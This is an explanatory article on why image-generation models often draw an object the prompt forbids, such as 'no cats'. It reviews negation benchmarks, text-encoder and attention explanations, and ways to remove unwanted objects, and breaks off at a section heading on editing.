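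### Did the model obey, or was it lucky?

Suppose 5% of a model's pictures contain a cat when the prompt includes "no cats". To judge that result, we need to know how often cats appear when the prompt doesn't mention them. If that rate is 50%, adding "no cats" has cut it by 90%, but if it is 0.1%, adding "no cats" has made pictures with cats fifty times more common.

A model could ignore the word "not" and still draw a correct picture if the forbidden thing was unlikely to appear anyway. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cup that is not flying. *Negation without Confusion* (Park, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that image models tend to draw bread in "a bakery without bread" but reliably leave it out of an ordinary room. The paper explains this by how strongly the models associate bread with each place. That may be right, but most rooms would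 have no bread in them even if the prompt didn't mention it, so leaving it out doesn't show that the models followed the instruction.

A model can also pass a test by leaving out too much. If the prompt asks for "a non-wooden bench" and the picture has no bench, it contains no wooden bench, but the user didn't get the bench they asked for.

Checking the pictures is also difficult, because the software researchers use to judge them often misreads negation too. Elfatairy and colleagues collected three human verdicts on each of 600 pictures and compared them with the answers of eight models that answer questions about images. When they changed questions like "is the bench wooden?" to "is the bench non-wooden?", all eight models agreed less with people, by 1.3 to 18.8 points on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. A reliable judge would reverse its answer whenever a statement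 is negated. Qwen3-VL-32B did so for 77.5% of the negated statements, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for only 40.7%.

### The largest test

*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, November 2026) introduces T2I-NSI, a benchmark built from pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt puts an ambulance on a rural highway and the second specifies that there is not an ambulance on the road. Each model draws both prompts, from the same starting noise where the system allows it. The benchmark avoids negated questions by checking only whether the object is there.

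Three programs then look for the ambulance in each picture. CLIP measures how well a picture matches a phrase, InstructBLIP answers questions about pictures, and GroundingDINO detects objects. Each gives a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers take the median. If R⁺ is the median for the picture that should have the object and R⁻ the median for the one that shouldn't, then

score = R⁺ − R⁻

A model would score 1 if it always drew the object when asked and always left it out when told to, and about 0 if it ignored the negation.

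The researchers used a language model to write 759,869 pairs of prompts about 5,082 objects, and had three open models draw about a fifth of them. They also tested three commercial models on up to 1,200 pairs written by another language model, for a total of 916,272 images. The open models scored at most 0.038. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, both from 2025, scored about 0.09.

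The researchers also sorted the pairs by outcome, treating a median of at least 0.7 as high and one of at most 0.3 as low. A success means a high R⁺ and a low R⁻:

| Model | Score | Success | High in both pictures | High, then only partly reduced | R⁺ too low to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 0.038 | 0.29% | 15.5% | 12.1% | 71.8% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.031 | 0.06% | 13.0% | 12.5% | 74.2% |
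| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.020 | 0.03% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 73.6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.093 | 1.58% | 11.4% | 24.8% | 62.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 0.090 | 1.95% | 7.7% | 19.0% | 71.4% |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.027 | 0.00% | 19.3% | 13.2% | 67.5% |

The second and third columns of percentages together show under-suppression, which means drawing a forbidden object fully or in part despite the negation. Every model did this far more often than it succeeded. The fourth column's percentages are very different in size from the third's, and the fourth column provides little information about negation.

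The commercial models had been tested on different prompts, so Gautam and colleagues also gave those prompts to the open models. GPT-Image-1.5 still scored 3.5 times as high as the open models' average, and Gemini scored 3.3 times as high. Midjourney did no better than the open models, though its test had only 228 pairs.

Models almost never drew the object only when the prompt forbade it. This happened in 5 of about 456,000 pairs from the open models and in none from the commercial ones. But only about 0.6% of pairs had an R⁺ low enough to qualify. Without cutoffs, 4.2% to 8.3% of pairs had an object score more than 0.10 higher in the negated picture than in the other one.

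Neither figure shows whether writing "no cats" can make a model draw a cat it otherwise wouldn't. Both prompts in each pair name the object, so the benchmark doesn't measure what the model draws when the prompt doesn't mention it.

### What does a score of 0.09 mean?

It does not mean that the model obeys 9% of the time. In this invented pair, both pictures contain a cat, but a cushion half hides the second one:

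| Program | "A sofa with a cat" | "A sofa with no cat" |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GroundingDINO | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Median | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The pair scores 0.09 although the model failed. If every pair were like this one, the average would be 0.09 with no successes. A model could also average 0.09 by removing the object completely in 9 pairs out of 100 and ignoring the negation in the rest.

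A success can also get a low score. Suppose the second picture had no cat, but only InstructBLIP detected this, with a score of 0.05. The median would be 0.60 and the pair would score 0.12, hardly more than before. Something like this probably happened in the real data. On average, InstructBLIP's scores fell by 0.09 to 0.16 between the two pictures, while CLIP's changed by at most 0.004 and GroundingDINO's by at most 0.011.

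CLIP is also a large part of why the numbers in the last column of the earlier table are so high. Most of its scores were between 0.58 and 0.63 whatever the picture showed, so the median could reach 0.7 only if both of the other programs scored the object that high. The table's percentages also depend heavily on the cutoffs, which the researchers set by hand. When they tried other values, the share of pairs outside the four clear-cut categories ranged from 10% to 97%.

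Human ratings give a clearer picture of the open models. Gautam and colleagues asked nine annotators, who didn't see the prompts, to rate how present each object was in 600 pairs of images from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512. The annotators judged the object clearly present in both images in 59.8% of pairs, while the software found this in 13% to 16% of pairs across the full benchmark. The annotators also found more successes, 6.2% against the software's 0.5% on the same pairs. The software's labels matched the annotators' for only 42% of pairs, barely better than chance.

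The annotators and the software agreed much more closely on how often the forbidden object was still visible. With a cutoff of 0.5, which the researchers chose after seeing the results, the object remained in 87.3% of the negated pictures according to the annotators and 85.3% according to the software. The annotators often disagreed with one another, and they did not check pictures from any commercial model, so the software's accuracy on GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini is unknown.

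### Is a plain "no cat" easier?

Many of the prompts in T2I-NSI are harder to follow than "no cat". Some negate an attribute, as in "an unlit lamp", and others negate a position or a combination of several things.

When the prompt negated only the presence of an object, FLUX.2 scored 0.051, its best result for any kind of target. Qwen-Image-2512 scored 0.019 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.017, both lower than their scores for negated attributes. All three models did worst on negated positions, such as "not on the table".

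The open models did best when the prompt replaced a word with its opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", and worst when it used "no" or "not". In one example, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 both left out a tiger that the prompt described as absent from a jungle clearing. When another prompt said an ambulance was "not" on the road, all three models drew it. The two prompts also describe different scenes, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of wording.

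Park and colleagues tested how well several older models handled different negative words, using a program that answers questions about the pictures. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 both scored 0.76 out of 1 on prompts with "no" but only 0.25 on prompts with "without". SDXL's scores were nearly equal, at 0.43 for "no" and 0.41 for "without". Some of the gap may come from differences in the scenes paired with each word, but a user can easily try "no cats" if "without cats" fails.

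### Colours are harder to forbid than positions

NegT2IBench, from October 2026, uses 4,800 prompts about everyday objects. Each prompt contains up to two positive statements, such as "a red cup", and up to two negated ones, such as "a non-red cup". Eleven model configurations, all with public weights, each drew four pictures per prompt, for a total of 211,200. Elfatairy and colleagues checked the pictures with object detectors, image classifiers and geometric measurements. These checks matched people's judgments about as well as the best question-answering judge did.

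NegT2IBench requires every object in a prompt to appear, including those in negated statements, so a model can't pass "a non-red cup" by leaving out the cup. The benchmark therefore tests requests such as "a non-black cat" or "a cat that is not near the sofa", but not "no cat".

Nine of the eleven configurations did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. The exceptions were two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. On average, accuracy changed as follows:

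| Statement about | Positive | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 85.0% | 31.3% |
| Near or far | 45.8% | 43.2% |
| In front or behind | 41.7% | 44.0% |

The 31.3% pass rate for colour is worse than it may look, because avoiding one colour should be easy. A model that picked at random from the benchmark's ten colours would avoid red 90% of the time, while one that ignored "non-" and drew red cups as reliably as before would pass at most 15% of the time. The actual rate is much closer to 15%, so the negation had some effect but usually not enough.

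Even with positive statements, models placed objects correctly for near and far less than half the time, so they had little accuracy to lose when the statements were negated. The small change is therefore not evidence that they understand those negations. The apparent improvement for front and behind comes largely from the scoring software, which marked images wrong for positive statements and right for negated ones when it could not tell which object was in front.

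Of the 280,067 statements that the models failed, 41.5%, or about 116,000, failed because the picture showed exactly what the prompt forbade. The benchmark evaluated 237,600 negated statements, so models drew the forbidden attribute or relation about 49% of the time. Some of those violations happened by chance, since two objects have to be either near each other or far apart.

Models did worse when a prompt contained several prohibitions. Janus-Pro-7B had the highest accuracy on prompts with one negated statement, 54.8%, but when prompts had two, it got both right in only 25.8% of pictures. Rankings also changed between benchmarks, so doing well on one kind of negation evidently doesn't mean a model will do well on another. The small version of FLUX.2 scored highest of the open models in T2I-NSI but had the lowest accuracy on a single negated statement in NegT2IBench, 29.0%.

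### How well do commercial models obey a plain "no"?

Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, tested prompts much closer to "no cats". They used templates to write prompts that ruled out an object with words such as "no" and "without", then checked whether it appeared in the picture. GPT-Image-1.5, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image and Ideogram v3 drew the forbidden object in at most 12% of pictures, while five open models drew it in 34% to 64%.

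For GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini, this seems to contradict T2I-NSI, where less than 2% of pairs succeeded. The difference probably comes from how the two studies count success. T2I-NSI requires a high score in one picture and a very low score in the other, and includes many harder kinds of negation. Huang and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5, judge whether each picture contained the forbidden object. Its judgments agreed fairly well with people's across the whole benchmark, but the paper doesn't give a separate figure for these prompts. The 12% is more relevant to a user who writes "no cats".

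Luck alone can't easily explain why the commercial models did better, because the open models often drew the same objects from the same prompts. But the commercial systems rewrite prompts before drawing, and Huang and colleagues found that rewriting helps mostly when it removes the object's name. Some of the difference may therefore come from the rewriting rather than the image model.

Even a 12% failure rate would annoy people, because someone who made eight independent pictures with "no cats" in the prompt would have a 64% chance of getting at least one cat.

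The commercial models also did much worse when the prompt mentioned an object that didn't belong in the scene but never used a word like "no". When asked for a coach "as fierce as a tiger", Gemini put a tiger on the team's emblem and banner. For prompts with comparisons like this, each of the eight systems drew the object inappropriately in at least 32% of pictures. So a prompt for a sofa "as soft as a cat" might produce a picture of a sofa with a cat on it.

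### What about the newest models?

OpenAI has released three image models since GPT-Image-1.5, and there is little evidence on them. *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-Image-2 (the model behind Images 2.0) and Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, on simple scenes of coloured cubes, cylinders and spheres. Some prompts included rules such as "No object is sphere". People marked every object in the pictures so that a logic program could check the rules.

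The best model satisfied 98% of the rules in one single-object category, but the single-object rules include positive ones, such as having a red object in the scene, so this figure doesn't measure exclusions alone. The best model's accuracy fell from 84% to 20% when a prompt contained several rules. Abraham and colleagues also told the models to draw an empty scene if the rules contradicted each other, and the best model recognised only 23% of those prompts.

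The other evidence on GPT-Image-2 is the coloured-ball test in *Collection of GPT-image-generator 2.0 issues, bugs, and work-around tips*, where the system appeared to obey three exclusions in a row. The test is useful because a model that ignored the exclusions would almost certainly have drawn the forbidden colours. But three successes out of three are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. ChatGPT may also have rewritten the prompt as a list of the permitted colours, which would have removed the negation.

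The user whose generator kept producing infographics had the opposite experience. This is also only an anecdote, but it is closer to the case of the cat in the railway station than the coloured balls are, because the user was forbidding a style that the system was already adding.

There seems to be no published measurement of how often Images 2.5, Images 2.6 or Google's Nano Banana 2 draws a forbidden object. For Images 2.0 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the closest available measurements are the LogicVal results, which combine exclusions with other rules.

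### Testing a ban on an unrequested cat

*Exploring the AI Obedience* (2026) counts any unrequested addition, such as a decorative texture, as a failure when the prompt excludes something or asks for a very simple picture. An unrequested cat in such a picture would also count as a failure. But T2I-NSI and NegT2IBench both choose what to forbid without first checking what the model adds without being asked.

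A proper test would begin with a model and a scene in which unrequested cats are fairly common. It would then compare four prompts:

- **"A kitchen"** gives the usual rate of cats.
- **"A kitchen with no cats"** shows how far the ban changes that rate.
- **"A kitchen with no bicycles"** shows whether any ban has the same effect, perhaps by making the scene emptier.
- **"A kitchen with a cat"** confirms that the model can draw a cat there and that the software can detect it.

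Existing benchmarks mostly lack the first prompt. Elfatairy and colleagues suggest adding a control that omits the forbidden attribute or relation, but leave it for future work. Huang and colleagues come closer by replacing the object's name with a blank and counting how often the object still appears. In a negated prompt, though, this leaves the word "no" in place, so an ordinary prompt without a negation would be a cleaner comparison.

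If cats normally appeared in 10% of kitchen pictures, the test would need about 435 pictures from each of the first two prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 5%. As in the earlier tests, each picture should come from a fresh chat with memory off, and the researchers should save any rewritten prompt the system provides, to check whether the ban reached the image model.

The same test with pictures of railway stations could show whether the ban itself causes cats to appear. If cats normally appear in 0.1% of station pictures, 400 pictures made without the ban would probably contain none. If adding "no cats" raised the rate to 5%, about 20 of another 400 pictures would contain a cat.

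## Why can naming an object to forbid it bring it into the picture?

When a user writes "no cats", the model may ignore the "no", or the instruction may backfire and make a cat more likely than if the user had never mentioned one. Detecting these two failures requires different comparisons.

The effect can be tested by comparing how often cats appear in pictures made from the prompts "a room", "a room with no cat" and "a room with a cat". If cats appear about as often with "a room with no cat" as with "a room with a cat", the negation has little effect. If they appear more often with "a room with no cat" than with "a room", the words "with no cat" are adding cats.

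A model that ignored "no" completely would also add cats to scenes where they were otherwise uncommon, because b would equal c. If a model ignores "no" only sometimes, the same ban can remove cats from kitchens, where they are otherwise common, and add them to railway stations, where they are rare.

In the opening example, the model had already added cats to three pictures without being asked. It might have added one to the station picture even without the ban, so that cat is poor evidence that the ban caused it to appear.

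### Captions rarely mention what is missing

People who caption pictures mostly describe what they can see. In *Pragmatic factors in image description*, Van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott (2016) searched two collections of crowd workers' captions for words such as "no", "not" and "without". These words appeared in 0.56% of the captions in one collection and 0.54% in the other.

Few of those captions would help a model learn what "no cat" means. People tend to mention an absence when they expected the thing to be there, as in "a man without a shirt". In the first collection, 32% of the negations were about missing shirts and another 7% about missing shoes. A model can learn what "without a shirt" looks like because a bare chest is visible, but a room without a cat looks like any other room. People might write "no cat" under a picture of an empty cat basket, but they would rarely write it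 under other pictures without cats.

Captions from the web are similar. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, found negation words in 2.9 million of the 414 million captions in LAION-400M, or 0.7%. Many of these negations had nothing to do with what the picture showed, as in a caption about changing a car battery without losing settings.

Ignoring "no" therefore causes a model few errors in training. If 1,000 captions contain the word "cat" and three mean that there is no cat, a model that always treats the word as meaning that a cat is present will be right 997 times.

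If a shortage of examples causes the problem, adding more should help. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested this with CLIP, which early versions of Stable Diffusion use as their text encoder. They gave CLIP pictures with four possible captions each, and it chose the right one 39.2% of the time. More training on about 10 million ordinary captioned pictures lowered this to 34.7%. Training on the same pictures with captions that also mentioned absent objects raised it to 47.3%, and adding sets of right and wrong captions raised it to 54.4%.

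Because the pictures were the same, the improvement must have come from the captions and the way CLIP trained on them. But even after training on tens of millions of new captions, CLIP was still wrong nearly half the time, so scarcity is probably only part of the explanation. *Not Just What's There* (2026) still lists scarcity as a cause, along with CLIP's general bias towards reading negated sentences as positive.

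### How similar are "cat" and "no cat" to an encoder?

The numbers that a text encoder produces form one or more lists, called vectors. Researchers often compare two vectors, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The answer is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

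As an invented example, suppose an encoder uses three numbers, which stand for "room", "cat" and "negation":

| Prompt | Vector | Similarity to "a room with no cat" |
|---|---|---|
| "a room" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.69 |
| "a room with a cat" | (1, 1, 0) | 0.98 |
| "a room with no cat" | (1, 1, 0.3) | 1 |

This encoder's vector for "a room with no cat" is almost the same as its vector for "a room with a cat", and much less similar to its vector for "a room". An image model that relied on the vector's overall direction would usually draw the cat.

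CLIP seems to behave somewhat like this. Alhamoud and colleagues wrote 24 captions saying that an object was present and 24 saying that it was absent. When they plotted CLIP's vectors for these captions, the two groups overlapped. On one set of photographs, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, CLIP chose the right caption 82% of the time when that caption said what was present, but only 3% of the time when it said what was absent.

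A score that far below chance means CLIP was making a consistent mistake. Suppose a picture shows a dog and no cat, and the options include "This image does not include a cat" and "This image does not include a dog". A model that ignores "not" will choose the caption about the dog, because the picture shows a dog. Most of the models tested often made this kind of mistake, and larger versions of CLIP did no better.

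In *Do not think about pink elephant!*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) joined an abstract word and a concrete word with "not", as in "love not cat". On average, CLIP's vector for such a phrase was closer to the sum of the two words' vectors (cosine similarity 0.79) than to the first word's vector minus the second's (0.27).

This comparison is less convincing than it looks because CLIP's text vectors all point in broadly similar directions, and subtracting one from another cancels much of what they share. The difference would have a low similarity to almost any phrase, even if CLIP handled negation well. The other result, that a word was much closer to its own negation than to a synonym, is a little more informative.

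Turning a sentence into a vector doesn't have to lose the negation, because two very similar vectors can still differ in a way an image model can use. In the table, the third number perfectly separates "cat" from "no cat", and a model could learn to use it. Quantmeyer (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, located parts of CLIP's text encoder that process negation, so CLIP doesn't simply discard words like "no". Alhamoud and colleagues also found that an encoder trained only on text clearly separated positive and negated captions.

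### What happens when the picture attends to "cat"?

In Stable Diffusion's cross-attention, the calculation for one region of the picture is

output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

where each v is a vector computed from the encoder's output for one word, and each h is the weight that the region gives to that word. The weights are positive and add up to 1. A region can give "cat" very little weight, but it can't give it a negative weight. Training has also linked "cat" to fur and whiskers, while "no" doesn't correspond to anything visible.

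Models built on attention can represent absence, though Hwang and colleagues argue that they can't because they can only average words and never subtract one from another. The encoder's vector for "cat" can already reflect the "no" in front of it, and later layers could learn to respond to that vector by leaving the cat out. Language models also use positive attention weights, and they usually handle "no cats" correctly.

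Attention may still make it easy for an image model to respond to "cat" and miss "no". Hwang and colleagues didn't test this because they didn't measure which words the model attended to as it generated the pictures. A direct test would lower the weight on "cat" inside the network, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and count how many fewer cats appear.

### The pink-elephant study

In their main experiment, Hwang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model from 2022, prompts of the form "draw X without Y". X was an abstract word and Y a concrete one, such as "despair" and "cat" or "loneliness" and "turtle". They checked the pictures by hand and found the forbidden object in 75.54% of them.

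Two changes to the wording helped somewhat. Adding a dictionary definition of the abstract word reduced the failure rate to about 65%. Asking for a different object "instead of" the forbidden one reduced it to about 52%.

These prompts are an unusually hard test. "Despair" suggests little to draw, so the forbidden cat is the only concrete thing in the prompt. The failure rate may be lower for ordinary scenes, such as "a kitchen with no cat", because the prompt also includes a kitchen to draw.

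The researchers also tried DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT, but gave only examples. In one, which they present as a failure, they asked it to illustrate love "without depicting any cats". In another, they asked repeatedly in the same conversation for pictures without a pink elephant, and the elephant became more prominent. The earlier pictures could have caused this, as with the cats that persist within a session.

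The paper's title refers to a finding in psychology that people who try not to think of something, such as a white bear, often think of it more. The comparison is only an analogy, because people in that experiment understand the instruction but fail to follow it, perhaps because avoiding a thought involves checking for it. An image model that treats "no cat" as "cat" may never have encoded the instruction.

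Language models may offer a closer parallel. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that these models can suppress a forbidden word internally, only for the word to rebound and become more likely again. The rebound is strongest when the text also contains distractions with a related meaning. The study measured word probabilities using synthetic English prompts, so it doesn't show that image models behave similarly.

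### Does a ban do worse than silence?

Hwang and colleagues claim that forbidding an object can greatly raise its probability, but they didn't test prompts that leave the object out, such as "draw loneliness". Even so, Stable Diffusion is unlikely to put a turtle in most of its pictures of loneliness. If the forbidden objects would have appeared in 5% of the pictures without being mentioned, the ban made them about fifteen times as common.

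*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) shows similar failures with ordinary scenes. One prompt asked for a banana and two pieces of cheese on a plate, then added that a pink elephant, a gorilla or a white bear "cannot be seen anywhere". In the examples shown, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) included the unwanted animal even when a separate negative prompt named it. The paper also shows failures by Stable Diffusion 3 with a cake. These animals almost never appear alongside a plate of cheese, so even a few such pictures are good evidence that naming the animal caused it to appear. They don't show how often this happens, because the paper selected them as failures.

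Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between "a room" and "a room with no cat". The large benchmarks, including the one by Gautam and colleagues, lack prompts like "a room", which don't mention the object at all.

The evidence that naming an object to forbid it can make a model draw it is therefore indirect. It is fairly strong for older open models and objects that don't belong in the scene, but much weaker for the commercial models that mostly obey a plain "no", because some of the objects they still draw might have appeared anyway.

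### Would a better encoder solve the problem?

If CLIP's confusion of "cat" and "no cat" is to blame, replacing it with an encoder that handles negation better should fix the pictures. Park, Lee and colleagues made such an encoder, NegationCLIP, by training CLIP's text encoder on about 229,000 pictures with negated captions. They put it into existing image models without retraining the rest. Other researchers have since tested it too, with very different results:

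| Image model and test | With CLIP | With NegationCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, 107 negated prompts | 29.5% | 44.9% |
| SDXL, the same prompts | 30.8% | 42.1% |
| GALIP, the same prompts | 27.3% | 44.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, NegT2IBench, one negated statement | 44.1% | 44.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, NegT2IBench, all prompts | 14.5% | 14.9% |

The first two rows come from Park, Lee and colleagues, the third from *SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025), and the last two from Elfatairy and colleagues. The encoder helped a lot in one test and hardly at all in the other. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 are nearly the same model, so most of that difference must come from the tests themselves.

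The 107 prompts include "a street with no lights" and "a man not wearing a hat", which are fairly close to "a room with no cat". NegT2IBench instead has prompts for things like "a non-red cup", or for one object that is not above another. Most of NegationCLIP's extra training covered absent objects, so it may not have learned much about colours and positions.

The overall NegT2IBench score is also a poor measure of how well a model as old as Stable Diffusion 1.5 handles negation, because some prompts contain no negation and others name up to five objects, which the model often fails to draw together. The result for one negated statement is more relevant, but that change is also well within the margin of error. Elfatairy and colleagues also used different guidance weights in the two runs, 9.0 and 7.5, and warn that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder.

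Park, Lee and colleagues measured the gains on the 107 prompts by judging the pictures with mPLUG, a question-answering program whose answers agreed poorly with people's in Elfatairy and colleagues' study. The gains are probably real, though their size is uncertain. Random mistakes would usually hide an improvement rather than create one, and GALIP improved by a similar amount with a different judge.

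### Removing the cat before the encoder sees it

SpaceVLM's headline gain of up to 37 percentage points doesn't come from a better encoder. The method first uses a language model to split a prompt such as "a room but not a cat" into "a room" and "a cat". CLIP encodes the two parts separately, so it never has to interpret "not". The method then combines their vectors:

d = [sin(α + θ/2) e_a − sin(α − θ/2) e_n] / sin θ

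Here e_a is the vector for the wanted part, e_n is the vector for the unwanted part, and θ is the angle between them. The angle α sets how close two vectors must be to count as the same concept. For example, when α = 26° and θ = 32°, d is about 1.26e_a − 0.33e_n, so the image model receives "a room" with some of "a cat" subtracted.

Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues tested this on GALIP, which makes a picture from a single text vector. With ordinary CLIP, the share of pictures that included the wanted thing and left out the forbidden one rose from 27.3% to 59.7%. The 37-point gain was with another encoder, ConCLIP, which started at 11% because its pictures often lacked the wanted thing as well. The gain was 14 points with NegationCLIP, which already handled negation better.

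The method can't be used in Stable Diffusion without changes, because Stable Diffusion uses a separate vector for each piece of the prompt. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues leave adapting it to future work.

They also prove that no vector can be clearly similar to every picture without a cat, since those pictures have too little in common. This doesn't establish their claim that no single vector could mean "not a cat", because a vector that pointed away from cats could still give cats a lower score than everything else. Their own method also produces a single vector.

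Park, Singh and colleagues, whose bakery example appeared earlier, did something comparable with newer models. They had a language model write descriptions with and without the forbidden object, then used these to alter the prompt's vectors, leaving the image models unchanged. Scores rose from 0.46 to 0.60 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.66 to 0.84 for FLUX.1. These models can evidently draw a bakery without bread if they get suitable vectors.

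This doesn't prove that the encoder caused the original failure. In the same test, changing FLUX.1's attention step raised its score almost as much, to 0.83. Some of the bread may also come from the word "bakery" rather than from the ban.

The strongest evidence that CLIP isn't the only cause comes from models that don't rely on it. Qwen-Image uses a language model as its text encoder, and language models usually process a simple "no" correctly. But in Elfatairy and colleagues' test, Qwen-Image got 67.5% of pictures right with one positive statement and only 35.2% with one negated statement. An encoder may represent "no" clearly, but the part of the model that draws the picture must still learn how to use that information. If its training captions seldom mentioned absences, it had few examples to learn from.

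### When a language model reads the request first

A chat assistant's language model may understand "no cats", but this helps only if it writes a suitable prompt for the image model. Hwang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to "draw love, without white bear". ChatGPT rewrote this as a prompt for love without any representations of white bears, and DALL-E 3 drew a white bear.

The rewriter had kept the instruction not to include a bear, so the word "bear" was still in the prompt. It had also suggested a caring gesture between animals of different species. The bear could have come from that suggestion or from the ban, so even this example doesn't cleanly show that naming the bear brought it into the picture.

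Suppose the rewriter keeps the forbidden word with probability k. If b is the chance of a cat when the final prompt contains "no cat", and d is the chance when it doesn't mention cats, then

P(cat) = kb + (1 − k)d

With k = 50%, b = 40% and d = 0.2%, about 20% of the pictures will have a cat. Almost all of them come from prompts in which the rewriter passed on the user's instruction.

Deleting "no cats" from a prompt works well for a railway station, where the image model would rarely add a cat anyway. If the model adds a cat to a kitchen 28% of the time without the phrase, deleting it only returns the rate to 28%. To lower that rate, the rewriter would have to describe a room that leaves little place for a cat, such as one with a bare windowsill and empty chairs.

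Nobody seems to have published how often ChatGPT or Gemini keeps the forbidden word when it rewrites a request, so k is unknown for both.

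## What else removes an unwanted object, and at what cost?

When "no cats" fails, a user can change the wording, throw away the pictures with cats, edit them, or interfere with the model itself. It makes sense to try these roughly in order, because the later methods need more access and can damage more of the picture. If the cats come from earlier pictures or from memory, starting a new session or changing the memory settings is simpler than any of these methods.

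### Describing what should be there

Rewording the prompt as "a kitchen with herb pots along a sunlit windowsill" could help in two ways. It removes the word "cat", which may make cats more likely to appear, and it gives the model something else to draw in a place where it might have drawn one.

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, collected 200 cases in which an image model often added an object that the prompt didn't mention, such as a bathtub in "A bathroom". FLUX-dev, a model with public weights, left the object out of 14.38% of its pictures with the plain prompts, but only 3.88% when the researchers added "without" and the object's name.

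The ban made things worse, even though the model was already adding these objects. But this result comes from one open model, and a bathroom implies a bathtub much more strongly than a kitchen implies a cat.

The same result shows that deleting the ban from the prompt is not enough, because the object still appeared in about 86% of the pictures. The new wording also has to make the object less likely to appear. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether describing the space around the object does this.

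The indirect evidence is mixed. Open models did better in Gautam and colleagues' test when the prompt used an opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean". But three open models drew the Abusir Pyramids in plain sight when a prompt described them as "hidden from view", which avoids "no" but still names the pyramids.

The word "empty" isn't reliable either. In *Negation without Confusion*, Park and colleagues found that FLUX.1 scored 0.450 out of 1 on prompts with "empty" and 0.762 on prompts with "no", though the two sets of prompts also described different scenes. The prompt "An empty windowsill in sunlight" may therefore work less well than one that asks for herb pots on the windowsill, because the pots give the model something definite to draw. This is a guess that anyone with an open model could test in an afternoon.

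OpenAI's advice only partly matches this approach. In its guide to Images 2.6, OpenAI recommends describing the composition, materials and lighting, which leaves less for the model to fill in. It also recommends saying what to exclude, and its sample prompts include "no watermarks" and "Do not add new elements or text". The guide doesn't suggest leaving out the name of an unwanted object, and it has no measurements for either approach.

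Both could be right for different models. FLUX-dev did worse when the prompt banned an object, while the commercial models that Huang and colleagues tested mostly left the object out when the prompt used a plain "no". One of those models was GPT-Image-1.5, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on 1 December 2026, so users of newer models may want to try both kinds of prompt.

The 2.6 guide also shows what a model can add when the prompt leaves details open. OpenAI requested a paper-cut illustration of a football team celebrating a championship, without describing the trophy. At low complexity, the model put a crown on the trophy. At medium complexity, it added a laurel wreath to the cup and crests to the shirts. One picture per setting proves little, but these two give no reason to expect that low complexity will prevent an unwanted cat.

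Rewording the prompt is easy to try, but it changes the picture. A user who fills the windowsill with herb pots to keep cats off it may not want the pots either. Rewording also blocks only the places that the prompt describes. If 28% of kitchen images have a cat and half of those cats sit on the windowsill, filling the windowsill leaves a cat in at least 14% of the images, and more if some of the cats appear on a chair instead.

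### Making several pictures and discarding the cats

If each picture independently has a 30% chance of containing a cat, the chance that four pictures all contain one is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. On average, the user needs to generate about 1.4 pictures (1/0.7) to get one without a cat. Even if the chance were 80%, the user would need only five pictures on average, although four in a row would all contain cats 41% of the time.

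These figures assume that the pictures are independent, but pictures from one session may not be. Suppose 30% of pictures still have cats overall, but a picture made just after one with a cat has an 80% chance of having one too. The probability that four pictures in a row all have cats is then 0.3 × 0.8³, or 15%, about nineteen times what it would be if the pictures were independent. Making each picture in its own chat avoids this dependence.

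Discarding pictures is slow, but it is the only method here that doesn't disturb the rest of the picture. If x is a picture without a cat, then

p(x | prompt, no cat) = p(x | prompt) / (1 − P(cat | prompt))

When the user throws away every picture that contains a cat, each cat-free picture becomes more likely by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. Things that often appear with cats, such as blankets and baskets, will become a little rarer, because some of the discarded pictures contain them.

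A person can check a few pictures for cats by eye, but checking thousands requires software. The detection system that Elfatairy and colleagues built for their negation benchmark took 0.78 seconds per picture and 6.3 GiB of graphics memory. The question-answering model that agreed best with people took 0.99 seconds and 62.8 GiB. Question-answering models are less reliable when the question is negated, so "Is there a cat?" is a better question than "Is the room free of cats?"

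A detector's mistakes matter most when cats are common. Suppose it misses 5% of the pictures with cats and wrongly rejects 2% of those without. About 2% of the accepted pictures will have cats if 30% of the originals do, and about 17% will if 80% of the originals do. Lowering the detector's threshold catches more half-hidden cats but also discards more good pictures, and the developer pays for every discarded picture.

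### Editing the cat out

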